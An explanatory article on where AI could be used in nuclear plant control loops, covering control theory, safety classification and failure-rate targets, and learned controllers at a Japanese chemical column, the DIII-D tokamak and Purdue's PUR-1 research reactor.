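# Where AI can sit in a nuclear plant's control loops

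## How a nuclear plant is controlled and what each loop must guarantee

A nuclear power plant splits uranium atoms to make heat and uses the heat to make steam that drives a turbine. While the plant runs, automatic controllers hold water levels, pressures and reactor power near chosen values. A separate protection system can shut the reactor down, and a control room crew monitors both systems. Engineers elsewhere on the site plan maintenance and study past failures. Artificial intelligence (AI) here mostly means software whose behaviour comes from training on data. Researchers and companies have proposed using it in all of these jobs, and what they would have to prove differs greatly from job to job.

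Most of that difference comes from where in the plant the AI sits. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) maps the possible places. Andreas Bye works at the Halden research project in Norway, which studies how people and technology run plants together. He recalls that only a few years ago the nuclear industry would not discuss AI. He advises defining the places first, then setting the requirements for each according to its risk, and only then looking at the technology.

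### A level controller on a tank

Bye starts with the simplest case, a controller that holds the water level in a tank. Water flows out at whatever rate the rest of the plant draws it, and flows in through a valve that the controller adjusts. A sensor measures the level. Someone has entered a target level, called the setpoint, say 2.00 metres. The controller subtracts the measured level from the setpoint and uses the difference, called the error, to work out how far to open the valve. The new flow changes the level, the sensor measures the change, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this arrangement a loop because the controller's output affects its next input.

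The classic rule for turning the error into a valve position is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) algorithm:

valve opening = resting opening + P × error + I × (error summed over time) + D × (rate of change of the error)

P, I and D are constants that an engineer chooses when tuning the loop. The proportional term responds to the current error, and on its own it leaves a gap between the level and its target. Suppose the valve rests at 40 per cent open and the controller adds 5 percentage points for every 10 centimetres of shortfall. If the outflow rises until the tank needs the valve at 50 per cent, the level settles 20 centimetres below the target, because only a shortfall of that size produces the extra 10 points. The integral term removes this gap by adding up the shortfall over time, so even a small one keeps opening the valve until the level is back at 2.00 metres. The derivative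 term responds to how fast the level is changing. It opens the valve early when the level is dropping fast and eases it back as the level nears the target, which reduces overshoot.

A badly tuned PID loop swings back and forth, and a noisy sensor makes its derivative term jumpy. But the whole controller is a one-line equation, and an engineer with a reasonable model of the tank can calculate, before installing it, how it will respond to a given disturbance. A learned controller replaces the equation's three constants with thousands or millions of numbers that are set by training on data or simulation rather than chosen individually.

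A reactor's level controller does the same job as the one on the tank, with more precautions. GE Hitachi Nuclear Energy's *BWRX-300 UK Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Chapter 7* (2025) describes the control architecture of a small boiling-water reactor. Above roughly 10 to 15 per cent power, its level controller changes the speed of the pumps that feed water to the reactor; at lower power it moves a small valve. The controller receives four level signals. If all four are valid, it averages the middle two. If three are valid, it uses the middle one; if two are valid, it averages them; and if only one is valid, it uses that one. Three processors do the calculation in parallel so that a fault in one does not disturb the plant.

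### Bye's map of the loops

Process control of this kind is the innermost loop on Bye's map. Around it is the shutdown loop, the protection system that stops the reactor when a measured limit is crossed. Engineers call such a stop a trip, or a scram when it drives the control rods into the core. A level controller works all day, so its mistakes tend to show, but a protection system may go unused for years, and a fault can stay hidden for much of that time. Designers have traditionally secured it with analogue back-up, different kinds of equipment doing the same job, and formal methods, which prove mathematically that software meets its specification. The industry has been wary of ordinary digital electronics in this loop, and Bye judges that the field does not seem ready for AI-based methods there.

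The third loop runs through people. Bye defines the control loop as the functions that "directly influence the plant state in real time", and he counts the operators among them. An operator reads a sensor's measurement on a display, decides what to do, and uses a switch to control a pump or valve. This is the same loop as on the tank, with a person in place of the PID algorithm. *Safety Related Systems and Instrumentation* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives an example of how this loop works alongside the shutdown loop. A "High" alarm marks a drift that is still inside the normal operating range, and an operator can correct it. A "High High" alarm marks a breach of that range. By then a safety system acts automatically, and the operator learns from the alarm what it has done.

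An AI system can be part of the control loop even if it doesn't operate any valves. If it filters the many alarms that a disturbance triggers, or suggests a diagnosis, and the crew acts on what it shows them, its errors can affect the plant within minutes. Bye sees possible uses for AI at each stage of the operators' work, from noticing a problem through diagnosis and planning to action.

Bye also draws a path that bypasses the control room, in which the AI monitors the plant and acts on it directly while operators keep some power to interrupt. Scales of autonomy measure how much of that power they keep. Bye thinks whether this arrangement is acceptable depends mainly on the worst that could happen. He thinks it might be acceptable for a nuclear battery in a satellite or a plant on the moon, but he expects that normal industrial plants will still require some human oversight.

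Conventional automation can already coordinate several control loops without AI. The BWRX-300 has a plant automation function that can coordinate the level, pressure, control-rod and turbine controllers through start-up and shutdown. Each controller responds to the function's commands only after operators have individually switched it into automatic mode, and the function issues no commands when the plant is off-normal.

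The last area on the map is off-line use, which sits outside the control loop. It includes predicting which components need maintenance, searching old event reports, and defending the business network against intruders. The users are mostly engineers and other specialists, who have time to check an answer before it affects the plant. Regulation is lighter for that reason, and new tools arrive here first. Bye cautions that poor maintenance can leave a latent failure in equipment that the operators will need later. Bye also warns that a search tool that starts to feed live advice to the control room has moved into the operator loop, even if it was built for another purpose.

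### Safety functions, classes and lines of defence

Regulators treat equipment more strictly the more safety depends on it. ONR's *Categorisation of safety functions and classification of structures, systems and components (SSCs)* (2025) defines a safety function as a specific purpose that the plant must accomplish for safety. A reactor's three top-level safety functions are to control the chain reaction, remove heat from the core and confine radioactive material. Designers sort the functions into categories by how much safety depends on them. They then give each piece of equipment a class according to the functions it delivers, and the class determines the standards for designing, building, testing and maintaining it. ONR wants designers to sort the functions first, without being influenced by any solution they already have in mind.

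On this logic, an AI component takes the class of the function it performs. A trained network that took over reactor level control would have the class assigned to reactor level control. Bye similarly argues that the requirements for checking a system should not change with the technology inside it.

The classes, of which Class 1 is the strictest, are part of a wider scheme called defence in depth. According to ONR's *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023), a plant has several levels of protection, as independent of one another as practicable, so that if one fails, the next compensates. GE Hitachi's BWRX-300 has five "defence lines", the fourth of which is divided into two parts.

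| Defence line | Purpose | What belongs to it | Equipment class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep failures from arising | Quality and safety margins in design, construction, operation and maintenance | Applies to all classes |
| 2 | Hold the plant in its normal range and catch disturbances early | Level and pressure control, control-rod positioning, early ("anticipatory") trips | 3 |
| 3 | Prevent core damage after a fault | Scram, closing off the reactor and its containment, starting the passive cooling condensers | 1 |
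| 4a | Do the same job if line 3 fails | A second route to scram, isolation and cooling; motors that drive the rods in | 2 |
| 4b | Prevent or limit a severe accident | Venting, boron injection | 3 |
| 5 | Protect the public after a large release | Off-site emergency measures | Mainly emergency planning |

The functions that most resemble Bye's tank controller are therefore in class 3. Below them, GE Hitachi has a group with no safety class, which includes water chemistry and effluent clean-up. A controller may belong to that group only if its failure cannot upset the plant. Designers also choose the limits so that the lines act in a set order, with the anticipatory trips of line 2 coming before the class 1 system has to respond. If the plant loses outside power, for instance, line 2 scrams the reactor at once, before the stopped feed pumps let the water level fall far enough to trigger line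 3.

Redundancy means having more equipment than the function needs. The class 1 protection system has three divisions in separate rooms, each with its own sensors, and it trips the reactor when two of the three call for it. A single failed division therefore can neither prevent a trip nor cause a spurious (unneeded) one. The design also deliberately favours shutdown. Electrical power holds the scram valves closed, so losing power drives the rods in, and the class 1 scram logic counts a failed sensor as a vote to trip. The class 3 anticipatory system instead favours continued operation, and does not trip if only one of its four signals is still valid. This is acceptable because two more lines of defence back it up.

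Voting protects against unrelated failures much better than against shared ones. Suppose that each division fails to respond once in 100 demands and that the failures are unrelated. The system misses a trip only when at least two of the three divisions fail together, which happens about three times in 10,000. Now suppose that one failure in twenty has a cause that all three divisions share, such as a fire or a common design error. Those shared failures alone add five missed trips in 10,000, more than all the unrelated ones, and adding more divisions would hardly help. ONR accordingly tells its inspectors that there is a limit to the reliability a designer may claim by adding redundancy.

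The remedy is diversity, which means using different equipment for the same function. In the BWRX-300, the class 1 scram forces the control rods in with pressurised water. The class 2 system runs on a different electronic platform with its own sensors, and if the hydraulics fail, electric motors insert the rods within minutes. Three copies of the same trained AI network, given the same unusual input, will all make the same error, so a two-out-of-three vote will not catch it.

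Regulators worried about shared software faults long before they worried about AI. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) advises that when a function of the highest category needs diverse safety systems and one of them uses computers, one of the others should not. GE Hitachi describes both its class 1 and class 2 protection systems as digital. It also provides manual scram switches with no software, but makes no claim on them for line 3. It seems the company would have to justify that choice to ONR.

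The remaining requirement is independence, which means that lower-class equipment must not be able to disturb higher-class equipment through a shared power supply, a shared sensor or a data cable. In the BWRX-300, data leave the class 1 system through one-way devices, and no class 3 equipment can send it anything while it is in service. The exception to this separation is the periodic recalibration of the neutron detectors inside the core. A class 3 computer calculates the correction factors, and operators take one division out of service, load the new factors and put it back. The design includes a semi-automatic version of the transfer, which still awaits a cyber-security assessment. If a learned model replaced the class 3 calculation, an AI would be adjusting the readings that the class 1 system uses to determine when to trip the reactor, even with no live connection between the two. This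 would be an example of the "hidden links" that Bye asks about between systems that look separate.

### How often each loop may fail

For equipment that acts only when needed, engineers use the probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does nothing when it should act. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, groups these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs). *Process safety SIL based systems*, a guide from the gas supplier BOC, describes a SIL as a measure of how well a system performs its safety function, as distinct from what the function is.

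| Level | Probability of failure on demand | In other words |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | Fails between once in 100 and once in 10 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | Between once in 1,000 and once in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | Between once in 10,000 and once in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | Between once in 100,000 and once in 10,000 |

A function that cuts a risk by a factor of ten or less falls below the safety integrity scale. Britain's Health and Safety Executive still expects chemical plants to specify, test and maintain such functions properly, and to keep them independent of the controls where reasonably practicable (*Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity*).

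GE Hitachi's initial targets for the BWRX-300 are less than one failure in 10,000 demands for class 1, one in 1,000 for class 2 and one in 100 for the class 3 functions that wait on standby. The company says it will demonstrate these figures in the final design. ONR considers one in 10,000 the best that anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system. On that view, the class 1 target is at the limit of what can be claimed, and all of SIL 4 is beyond it. By default, ONR allows a computer-based system a failure probability of about 0.3 and accepts anything better only with a robust justification, which usually combines evidence of excellent development with a thorough independent examination. Testing alone is slow, because demonstrating a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of trials.

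Bye mentions failure rates on the order of one in a million in nuclear process control, and contrasts them with AI engineers who may be content with 94 per cent correct answers. No single protection system in the BWRX-300 has a target that strict. Plants reach such rates by combining layers. If class 1 and class 2 both met their targets and failed independently, they would fail together about once in ten million demands. That figure depends heavily on the failures being independent, which is why so much of the architecture consists of separate rooms, separate sensors and one-way cables.

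Controllers that run all the time need a different measure, failures per year. They matter for safety because a controller that misbehaves can push the plant to the point where the protection system has to act. Roughly,

accident frequency = demands per year × probability of failure on demand

GE Hitachi wants its main controllers to fail no more than once in 100 years. If every such failure required a trip, and the trip failed once in 10,000 times, there would be one accident in a million years. ONR is far more cautious about complex or novel technology. Under its guidance, a control system that has run through two years of commissioning without a fault might still be assumed to fail once every two years. With the same protection system, that assumption makes the accident frequency fifty times higher.

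Another system protects the plant, but the process control loop must still guarantee that it won't overburden that system. ONR's principle is that controllers should handle normal disturbances without causing demands on safety systems, and that their faults should not cause such demands too often or take a safety system beyond its limits. A learned controller that tripped the reactor twice a year would fail that test, even if it saved energy on most days.

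### Three questions about risk

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines risk by three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? These questions are the core of probabilistic risk analysis, which the industry uses to estimate how safe a plant is. Bye says they remain just as valid with AI.

He applies the questions to a learned controller for a tank. For the first two, he relies on confinement and testing. Confining a component means limiting its inputs, outputs and connections so that its possible effects on the plant are known. If the controller sees only a level and a flow and can move only one valve, engineers can list the harm it might do (the tank overflows or runs dry) and test it for precisely that use. For the third question, he relies on the back-up safety systems, which limit the consequences if the controller still fails.

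The argument looks sound for consequences, but it is weaker for likelihood because it assumes that tests provide evidence about untested situations. How safe that assumption is depends on the AI.

### The kinds of AI, and why their failures resist listing

Three kinds of AI recur in proposals for nuclear plants. The first is a fixed trained network. Its developers train it on examples labelled with the right answers, or let it try actions in a simulator and reward good results (reinforcement learning), then freeze it before installation. The same input then always gives the same output, so Bye thinks engineers can to some extent treat it as ordinary software. The second is a controller that keeps learning while it runs. It can follow a plant that changes slowly with age, but the controller itself also changes after it has been tested. NCC Group's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies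 and AI framework* (2026), a study for ONR, concludes that the controller's owner would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which is likely to be infeasible in most cases. The third is the large language model, which produces text by continuing a prompt in a statistically likely way. It sometimes states plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. NCC Group sees no general way to eliminate these, so it concludes that the rest of the system must catch them.

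An analyst can check a PID loop or a rack of relays part by part, asking what happens if the sensor sticks, the valve jams or the power fails. NCC Group gives several reasons why this does not work for a trained network. Often nobody has a complete specification of what the network should do, because engineers who could write down the right answer for every input could probably program it without AI. The training data serve as the specification instead, and they may not match what the designers meant. Engineers also cannot trace a wrong output to a faulty part. The failures are systematic in principle, since the same input produces them each time, but nobody can say in advance which inputs will do so, and NCC Group therefore finds it more practical to treat the failures as if they were random. Retraining to remove one error alters the network's behaviour everywhere and may introduce others.

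When a system's output varies smoothly, good results at two neighbouring test points are decent evidence that it also behaves well between them. But a trained network can behave unexpectedly badly between points where it tested well. NCC Group concludes that testing alone is very unlikely to give enough confidence, because the number of possible inputs is usually so large.

That conclusion and Bye's optimism about confinement are mostly about different machines, so they conflict less than they seem to. NCC Group's examples are images and video, where no test programme could cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. But if a controller has only two or three inputs, each within a known range, a computer could test it on a very fine grid of values. If the controller also uses the plant's recent history, every sequence of readings counts as a separate input, and the number of cases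 climbs again. Confinement therefore helps a good deal, but it has to cover the history the controller uses as well as its current readings.

An average score can hide where a system's failures are concentrated. ONR makes this point about conventional control systems. If a system can perform 100 different actions and fails about once a year, it would be wrong to assume that each action fails once a century, because a single "rogue" action may account for every failure, and it may be the one that starts an accident. The same must be true of a network that is right 94 per cent of the time, if its errors fall in the rare conditions where a mistake does most damage.

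### What the safety case relies on

Before a plant may use any of this, its owner needs a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bye suggests looking at how far the safety claims in that argument depend on the AI itself. If a conventional system works in parallel, or a simpler device monitors the AI and can take over, the claims may depend on that system or device instead. The regulator, ONR, says its cautious failure rates for novel technology also have the effect of "forcing the main safety dependence to be placed elsewhere".

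Suppose the tank in the earlier example feeds the reactor, with a learned controller on its valve and a separate class 1 trip on low reactor level. The owner's safety argument can then rely on the trip rather than on the controller's skill, but the owner must still show that the controller cannot interfere with the trip and will not trigger it too often. If the same network decides when to trip, the owner must show that the network itself fails no more than once in 10,000 demands. Reliance on AI is harder to spot in the operator loop. If a safety case takes credit for the crew's response to an alarm, and an AI decides which alarms the crew sees, the case relies on the AI even if it never mentions it.

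Anyone proposing a use of AI must therefore establish whether the safety case relies on the AI or on something else. If it relies on something else, somebody must have shown that whatever it relies on works regardless of what the AI does.

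## Learned controllers in a chemical plant and a fusion device

Bye's example of a learned level controller comes from a real industrial plant, described in a talk at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2024 conference. He says the plant could not use a classic PID controller for the job, and that the trained replacement "worked perfectly". The commission's page for the session, NRC's *The Future of Nuclear*, lists the speaker as Elbert van der Bijl of Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, but does not name the plant. Van der Bijl's *AI Enables Industrial Autonomous Operations* (2023) described a distillation column in Japan owned by ENEOS Materials. The 2024 talk had nearly the same title, so it was almost certainly about this column.

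### The column at Yokkaichi

A distillation column is a tall heated vessel that separates liquids by their boiling points. The one at Yokkaichi separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from other hydrocarbons that boil at nearly the same temperature. Waste heat from elsewhere in the plant drives the boiling, and steam makes up any shortfall. The amount of heat affects the liquid level, the product's purity and the energy bill, and a rain shower can change how much heat the column needs.

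Bye's summary of what PID could not do is a little too simple. In *From Automation to Autonomy*, a set of Yokogawa slides, Chai (2026) explains that a PID loop did control the liquid level, while operators set two waste-heat valves by hand. A PID loop has only one target, so it cannot balance a steady level against the cost of steam. Yokogawa (2022) adds that PID handles several simultaneous disturbances poorly. The plant had also tried advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model of the process to adjust the setpoints of PID loops, but that failed too. Operators therefore readjusted the two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. This Yokogawa-sponsored article reports a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials.

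Yokogawa trained the replacement by reinforcement learning on a simulator of the plant. Takamitsu Matsubara, whose institute in Nara developed the algorithm with Yokogawa, considers the design of the reward (the score for each result) the key step, and says the team built knowledge of process control into it. A Yokogawa vice president wrote in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* that about 30 learning trials were enough.

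Engineers then ran the trained model on past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and on live data. For six months it only made recommendations. Operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. If the engineers could not explain what the model was doing, or could not see an energy benefit, they went back to training it.

The AI set both valves itself for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, when the plant shut down for maintenance. Operators adjusting the valves every 15 minutes would have done so about 3,360 times in that period. Nobody took over from the AI, and all the product met its specification. The operators were nervous at first because the AI moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. One of the plant's staff recalls in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* that several operators phoned to ask whether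 they could switch it off.

The AI resumed control after the shutdown. Over the following year it maintained the level while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, and it used 40 per cent less steam than operators had needed. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted it in March 2023. Sakura says it has now run for more than four years without problems related to the model. It keeps the level within 5 per cent of the target, though the staff would like 2 per cent. All these results come from the seller and its customer, who say little about how often operators have intervened since the first 35 days.

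The accounts also differ on whether the model stayed the same. In 2023 Yokogawa announced that the same model could remain in use after ENEOS Materials modified the plant during the shutdown. In its later interview with the staff, Yokogawa describes a new, more stable version that took over in April 2022. The difference may not matter to a chemical company, but a nuclear operator would need an exact record of the versions used, because tests of one version of a network are weak evidence about how the next will behave.

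The AI was, in Sakura's words, "never the only safety barrier". Engineers wrote fixed rules that limited its commands. The plant's alarms, emergency shut-off and interlocks (which block an action unless certain conditions hold) stayed active. Operators could also stop the AI at any time, but they then had to set the valves by hand again, because no conventional controller had ever managed to do the job.

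Yokogawa has since used the method at a larger plant. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes several coordinated controllers that manage the removal of acid gases from natural gas at Fadhili in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa introduced them in three phases and relied on the plant's existing safety functions. Cook (2025) reports that the plant now uses 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine, the solvent that absorbs the gases, and about 5 per cent less power. In November 2026 Yokogawa began selling a version of CENTUM, its main plant control system, with AI functions as standard (Yokogawa, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売*, 2026).

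### PACMAN on the DIII-D tokamak

The fusion device, a tokamak, needs far faster control than the chemical plant. It is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost their electrons. The aim is to make atomic nuclei fuse and release energy. gHale (2026) explains in *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* that disturbances in the plasma can grow within milliseconds, while detailed simulations take days or months. Trained networks can approximate the plasma's behaviour quickly enough to control it.

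PACMAN (Prediction and Control Using Machine Learning) is a software framework for running such networks. Researchers at Princeton University and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory built it for DIII-D, a research tokamak in San Diego. Most earlier learned controllers for fusion were stand-alone demonstrations, according to Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026). *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, the PACMAN paper by Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues (2025), describes a cycle of four steps.

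The input block collects the latest measurements and flags any that are out of date or physically impossible, such as a temperature below zero. Models then estimate what the plasma is doing or is about to do. Controllers turn the estimates into commands, such as more heating or less gas. The output block checks for conflicting commands, caps values at fixed limits, and passes the result to the lower-level software that operates the hardware. Models cannot exchange data with one another, and neither can controllers, so researchers can add a new model or controller without disturbing the rest.

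The team tested the framework in five experiments.

| Task | What the trained network produced | What determined the command | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the plasma pressure on target and create insulating layers in the plasma | Requests for heating power | The network, within fixed limits | 0.8 ms |
| Avoid tearing modes, instabilities that break up the magnetic structure | Probability of a tearing mode | Thresholds for re-aiming microwave beams | 0.6 ms |
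| Predict bursts of energy from the plasma's edge | Probability of a burst | A separate controller outside PACMAN | 0.2 ms |
| Suppress waves driven by fast particles | Strength of the waves | A proportional rule for beam power | 0.65 ms |
| Bring density and rotation to chosen profiles | A simplified description of the plasma | An optimiser that chose heating and gas flow | 15 ms |

Only in the pressure experiment did a network have full control of the commands. The team had trained it by reinforcement learning on a simulator, much as Yokogawa did. In the other experiments, a more conventional method came between the network and the hardware. When the predicted probability of a tearing mode rose above 10 per cent, for example, the controller re-aimed the first microwave source at the place where the instability would form. Above 20 per cent it re-aimed the second, and so on. The network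 gave about 200 milliseconds' warning, whereas conventional controllers detect a tearing mode only after it has started. The wave experiment was closer still to ordinary control:

change in beam power = P × (target wave strength − measured wave strength)

This is the proportional term of the tank controller, with a trained network in place of the level sensor. An engineer can check a rule like this by hand, so most of the uncertainty is in the measurement.

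A full cycle typically takes about 20 milliseconds, while a very focused human operator needs seconds, Rothstein told gHale. The equipment can be slower than the software. For example, re-aiming a microwave mirror takes about 100 milliseconds to affect the plasma. Rothstein and colleagues consider PACMAN unsuitable for vertical displacement events, in which the whole plasma moves up or down and can be lost in under a millisecond.

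PACMAN protects the machine mainly by withholding commands. If a controller's input has an error, the controller issues nothing. If two controllers send conflicting commands, the output block sends neither and informs the operators. Commands that pass these checks must also stay within minimum and maximum values for heating, gas, mirror angles and coil currents. Many of these limits also exist in the lower-level software, which can reject a request. Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can sometimes be more dangerous than a bad action, and suggest that future versions could shut the plasma down in a controlled way instead. A fission plant's scram logic has a safe default, because a failed sensor counts as a vote to trip, but a process control loop has no such obvious default. If the loop stops sending commands, the valve stays where it was while the plant keeps changing.

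Before the plasma started, people still set the targets, chose which controllers would run in each phase of the experiment, and decided how far ahead the tearing-mode model should predict. They could also replace the networks. Installing the first model took months, but the second took a couple of days. Rothstein describes retraining a model and installing the new one a week later, a pace that suits a research device better than a nuclear plant.

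### What a wrong action could do

On the column, an ordinary mistake wastes steam or spoils some product. In the worst case, if the pressure or level ran out of control and the protection also failed, butadiene, a flammable gas, could leak and cause a fire or an explosion. Cutting off the heat prevents most of the harm a bad valve setting can do.

A wrong command at DIII-D can make the plasma collapse, which ends the experiment and may damage the inside of the machine. The plasma holds very little fuel and its reactions stop once it cools, so a control error cannot produce a runaway reaction.

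In a fission plant, too, a bad level controller would usually have a modest result, with the protection system tripping the reactor and the owner losing some days of production. But the consequences could be far more serious if the protection also failed. Even after a successful shutdown, radioactive decay in the fuel gives off roughly 6 per cent of full power at first, and switching off the AI and closing a few valves would not remove that heat. Cooling has to continue long afterwards, or the core can melt and release radioactive material far beyond the site.

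### Bye's argument, tried on both machines

Bye relies on confinement and testing to determine what can go wrong and how likely it is, and on back-up safety systems to limit the consequences.

Confinement works well for the column because the AI moves two valves within fixed limits, so engineers can list the harm it might do: too much heat, too little, or valves that swing back and forth. The list holds however the AI chooses its moves, which matters because some of those moves surprised experienced operators. Japanese authorities encourage this kind of analysis. *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety*, from Japan's fire and disaster agency (FDMA), connects AI evaluation to established methods of listing a plant's possible failures.

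Limiting the software's commands provides less assurance for the tokamak. PACMAN limits each actuator separately, and a combination of permitted commands might still destabilise the plasma. Engineers therefore do not know the largest effect the software can have, even though they know the largest command it can send.

How likely a failure is remains hard to establish even for the column. Suppose failures occur at random at a constant rate of r per year. The chance of seeing none in T years is then

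e^(−rT)

This falls to 5 per cent when rT is about 3. A record of T years without failure therefore rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above 3/T per year. The 35-day trial rules out rates above about 31 failures a year. Four years without failure would lower the limit to 0.75 a year, or one failure every 16 months. GE Hitachi's target for its main controllers is one failure in 100 years, and demonstrating that by operation alone would take about 300 years without a failure. Demonstrating even the cautious rate that ONR might assume for a novel controller, one failure every two years, would take six years without a failure.

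This calculation favors the column, since it treats "no problems related to the model" as no failures at all and counts different versions of the model as one controller. A hundred plants could collect 300 years of experience in three years, but if each had its own trained model, it's not obvious that their records could be added together. Simulator tests are much faster, but they are only as reliable as the simulator, and an error in it could affect both the training and the test.

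PACMAN offers less evidence of this kind. It sends commands up to 50 times a second, but a DIII-D plasma lasts only seconds and successive commands respond to nearly the same conditions, so thousands of commands amount to far fewer independent tests. Rothstein and colleagues describe five successful experiments, but they leave the detailed results of most to separate papers and give no failure rate for the framework.

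Bye's argument about back-up is most convincing for the column, whose interlocks and emergency shut-off predate the AI and protect equally well against an operator's mistake. Conditions in the column also change slowly enough for people to step in, which nobody could do within PACMAN's 20 milliseconds. However, the control system that carries the AI's commands also contains some of the interlocks, and a nuclear regulator would want proof that a fault in the AI could not disable them. PACMAN's own limits are part of the same software as its controllers, so a safety argument would be stronger if it relied on the lower-level limits.

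Good backup protection can compensate, up to a point, for weak evidence about how often a controller fails. With the same protection system, a learned controller that failed 0.75 times a year would cause about 75 times as many accidents as one that met GE Hitachi's target. A second, independent protection system could close that gap, but the plant would then be relying on its last defences to make up for a controller that nobody had shown to be reliable.

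### What a fission plant could copy

A reactor's level controller could be restricted at least as tightly as the one at Yokkaichi. It needs only a few measurements and controls little more than the speed of the feed pumps, and engineers could limit both that speed and how fast it changes. Nuclear plants already have stronger and more separate protection than the chemical plant or the fusion device. It would also be worth copying the six months in which the Yokkaichi model only gave advice, because that period produced evidence from the real plant before the AI could move a valve.

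The reason for using AI applies less well to a reactor. Sakura says ENEOS Materials did not want to replace conventional controllers "where they already work well". It picked a job that still needed human attention every 15 minutes. Van der Bijl cites estimates that more than 65 per cent of industrial control loops underperform and up to 30 per cent run in manual mode. A reactor designer who already has a good conventional level controller has much less to gain from AI and would take on a new burden of proof.

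Engineers also can't learn from failures in a fission plant the way DIII-D's researchers can, because the consequences would be too serious. DIII-D exists for experiments, so its researchers can lose a plasma, try again, and use the results as training data. The network that predicts edge bursts learned from more than a decade of experiments, and an earlier Princeton team built a simulator for reinforcement learning from past DIII-D data, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Researchers use AI to stabilise nuclear fusion reactions*. Power reactors produce plenty of data too, but most of it shows steady operation, because operators try to avoid the disturbances that a learned controller would most need to have seen. A developer would have to get data on those disturbances from a simulator or from a research reactor, where changing the power is routine.

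## A reinforcement-learning model sets the power of a research reactor

In July 2026, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory (INL), the University of Illinois and Purdue University announced an experiment that used both a simulator and a research reactor. From Idaho, they adjusted the power of a small reactor on Purdue's campus in Indiana, first with an ordinary control loop and then with a model trained by reinforcement learning. INL's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes this as the first time a control system spread over several sites has remotely and automatically adjusted a research reactor's power in real time. Data-driven control of nuclear equipment is somewhat older. INL's *AI ML Symposium 11* (2023) programme lists a talk on such a system at MIT's graphite exponential pile, an assembly that needs an outside source of neutrons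 to sustain a chain reaction.

### A ten-kilowatt reactor

Purdue's reactor, PUR-1, has sixteen fuel elements in a pool about 5 metres deep. The water circulates without pumps to cool them. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Renewed Facility Operating License*, PUR-1 may operate at up to 10 kilowatts of heat and must never exceed 12. A large power reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, 300,000 times PUR-1's 10 kilowatts.

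PUR-1 dates from 1962 and ran on analogue controls until 2019. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Purdue's research reactor aids in advanced reactor development* (2025), it is the only facility that the commission has licensed with a fully digital safety and control system. Purdue University applied for the change in February 2017 and hoped for approval in August (*Submission of License Amendment Request, PUR-1, Docket 50-182*), but the amended licence dates from April 2019. The new equipment had the same number of measuring channels as the old, similar trip points, and main components that had been in industrial use for years, all advantages that a learned controller would initially lack.

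A reactor's power is steady when each fission causes, on average, exactly one more. Reactivity measures the departure from that balance. Pulling out a neutron-absorbing rod adds reactivity, and the power rises. More than 99 per cent of the neutrons appear at the moment of fission, but at PUR-1 about 0.75 per cent come later, from the decay of fission products, with average delays between a third of a second and just over a minute. Theos, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin*, model their effect with the standard point-kinetics equation:

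dn/dt = ((ρ − β) / Λ) × n + (λ₁C₁ + … + λ₆C₆)

Here n is the neutron population, ρ is the reactivity, β is the share of neutrons that are delayed (0.0075), and Λ is the average time between neutron generations. Each λC is the supply of delayed neutrons from one of six groups of decaying nuclei. As long as ρ is smaller than β, the first term is negative, so the power can keep rising only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrive. With PUR-1's figures, adding 0.05 per cent of reactivity raises the power by about 7 per cent almost at once and then by roughly 0.75 per cent a second, which is slow enough for software that acts once a second to keep up.

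### From Idaho to the rod

The laboratory says the software moved an "auxiliary control rod". This was almost certainly the device that Theos and colleagues describe in their August 2026 paper, which does not report the July experiment. It consists of indium foils, which absorb neutrons, in a sealed plastic container on an aluminium arm. A motor moves the arm in the reactor pool. The rod belongs to a test bed with its own controller, separate from the reactor's. If this was the rod, the signal went round the following loop:

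1. Neutron detectors measure the power, and the reactor's digital controller sends the readings to a data server.
2. A one-way data diode lets the readings out to PUR-1's digital twin, a simulation that stays in step with the reactor through live measurements.
3. DeepLynx, INL's data platform, connects the twin to INL's supercomputers in Idaho. A Microsoft cloud centre in Virginia forms part of the link.
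4. The control software calculates how far the auxiliary rod should move.
5. The command goes back to the test bed's controller, which drives the motor. The detectors register the new power, and the cycle starts again.

The team first ran this loop with what the laboratory calls a digital control loop, then with the learned model. The announcement does not name the first algorithm, but it may have been the PID controller that Purdue has for the auxiliary rod. The order was sensible either way, because a fault in the first stage could only come from the link or the equipment.

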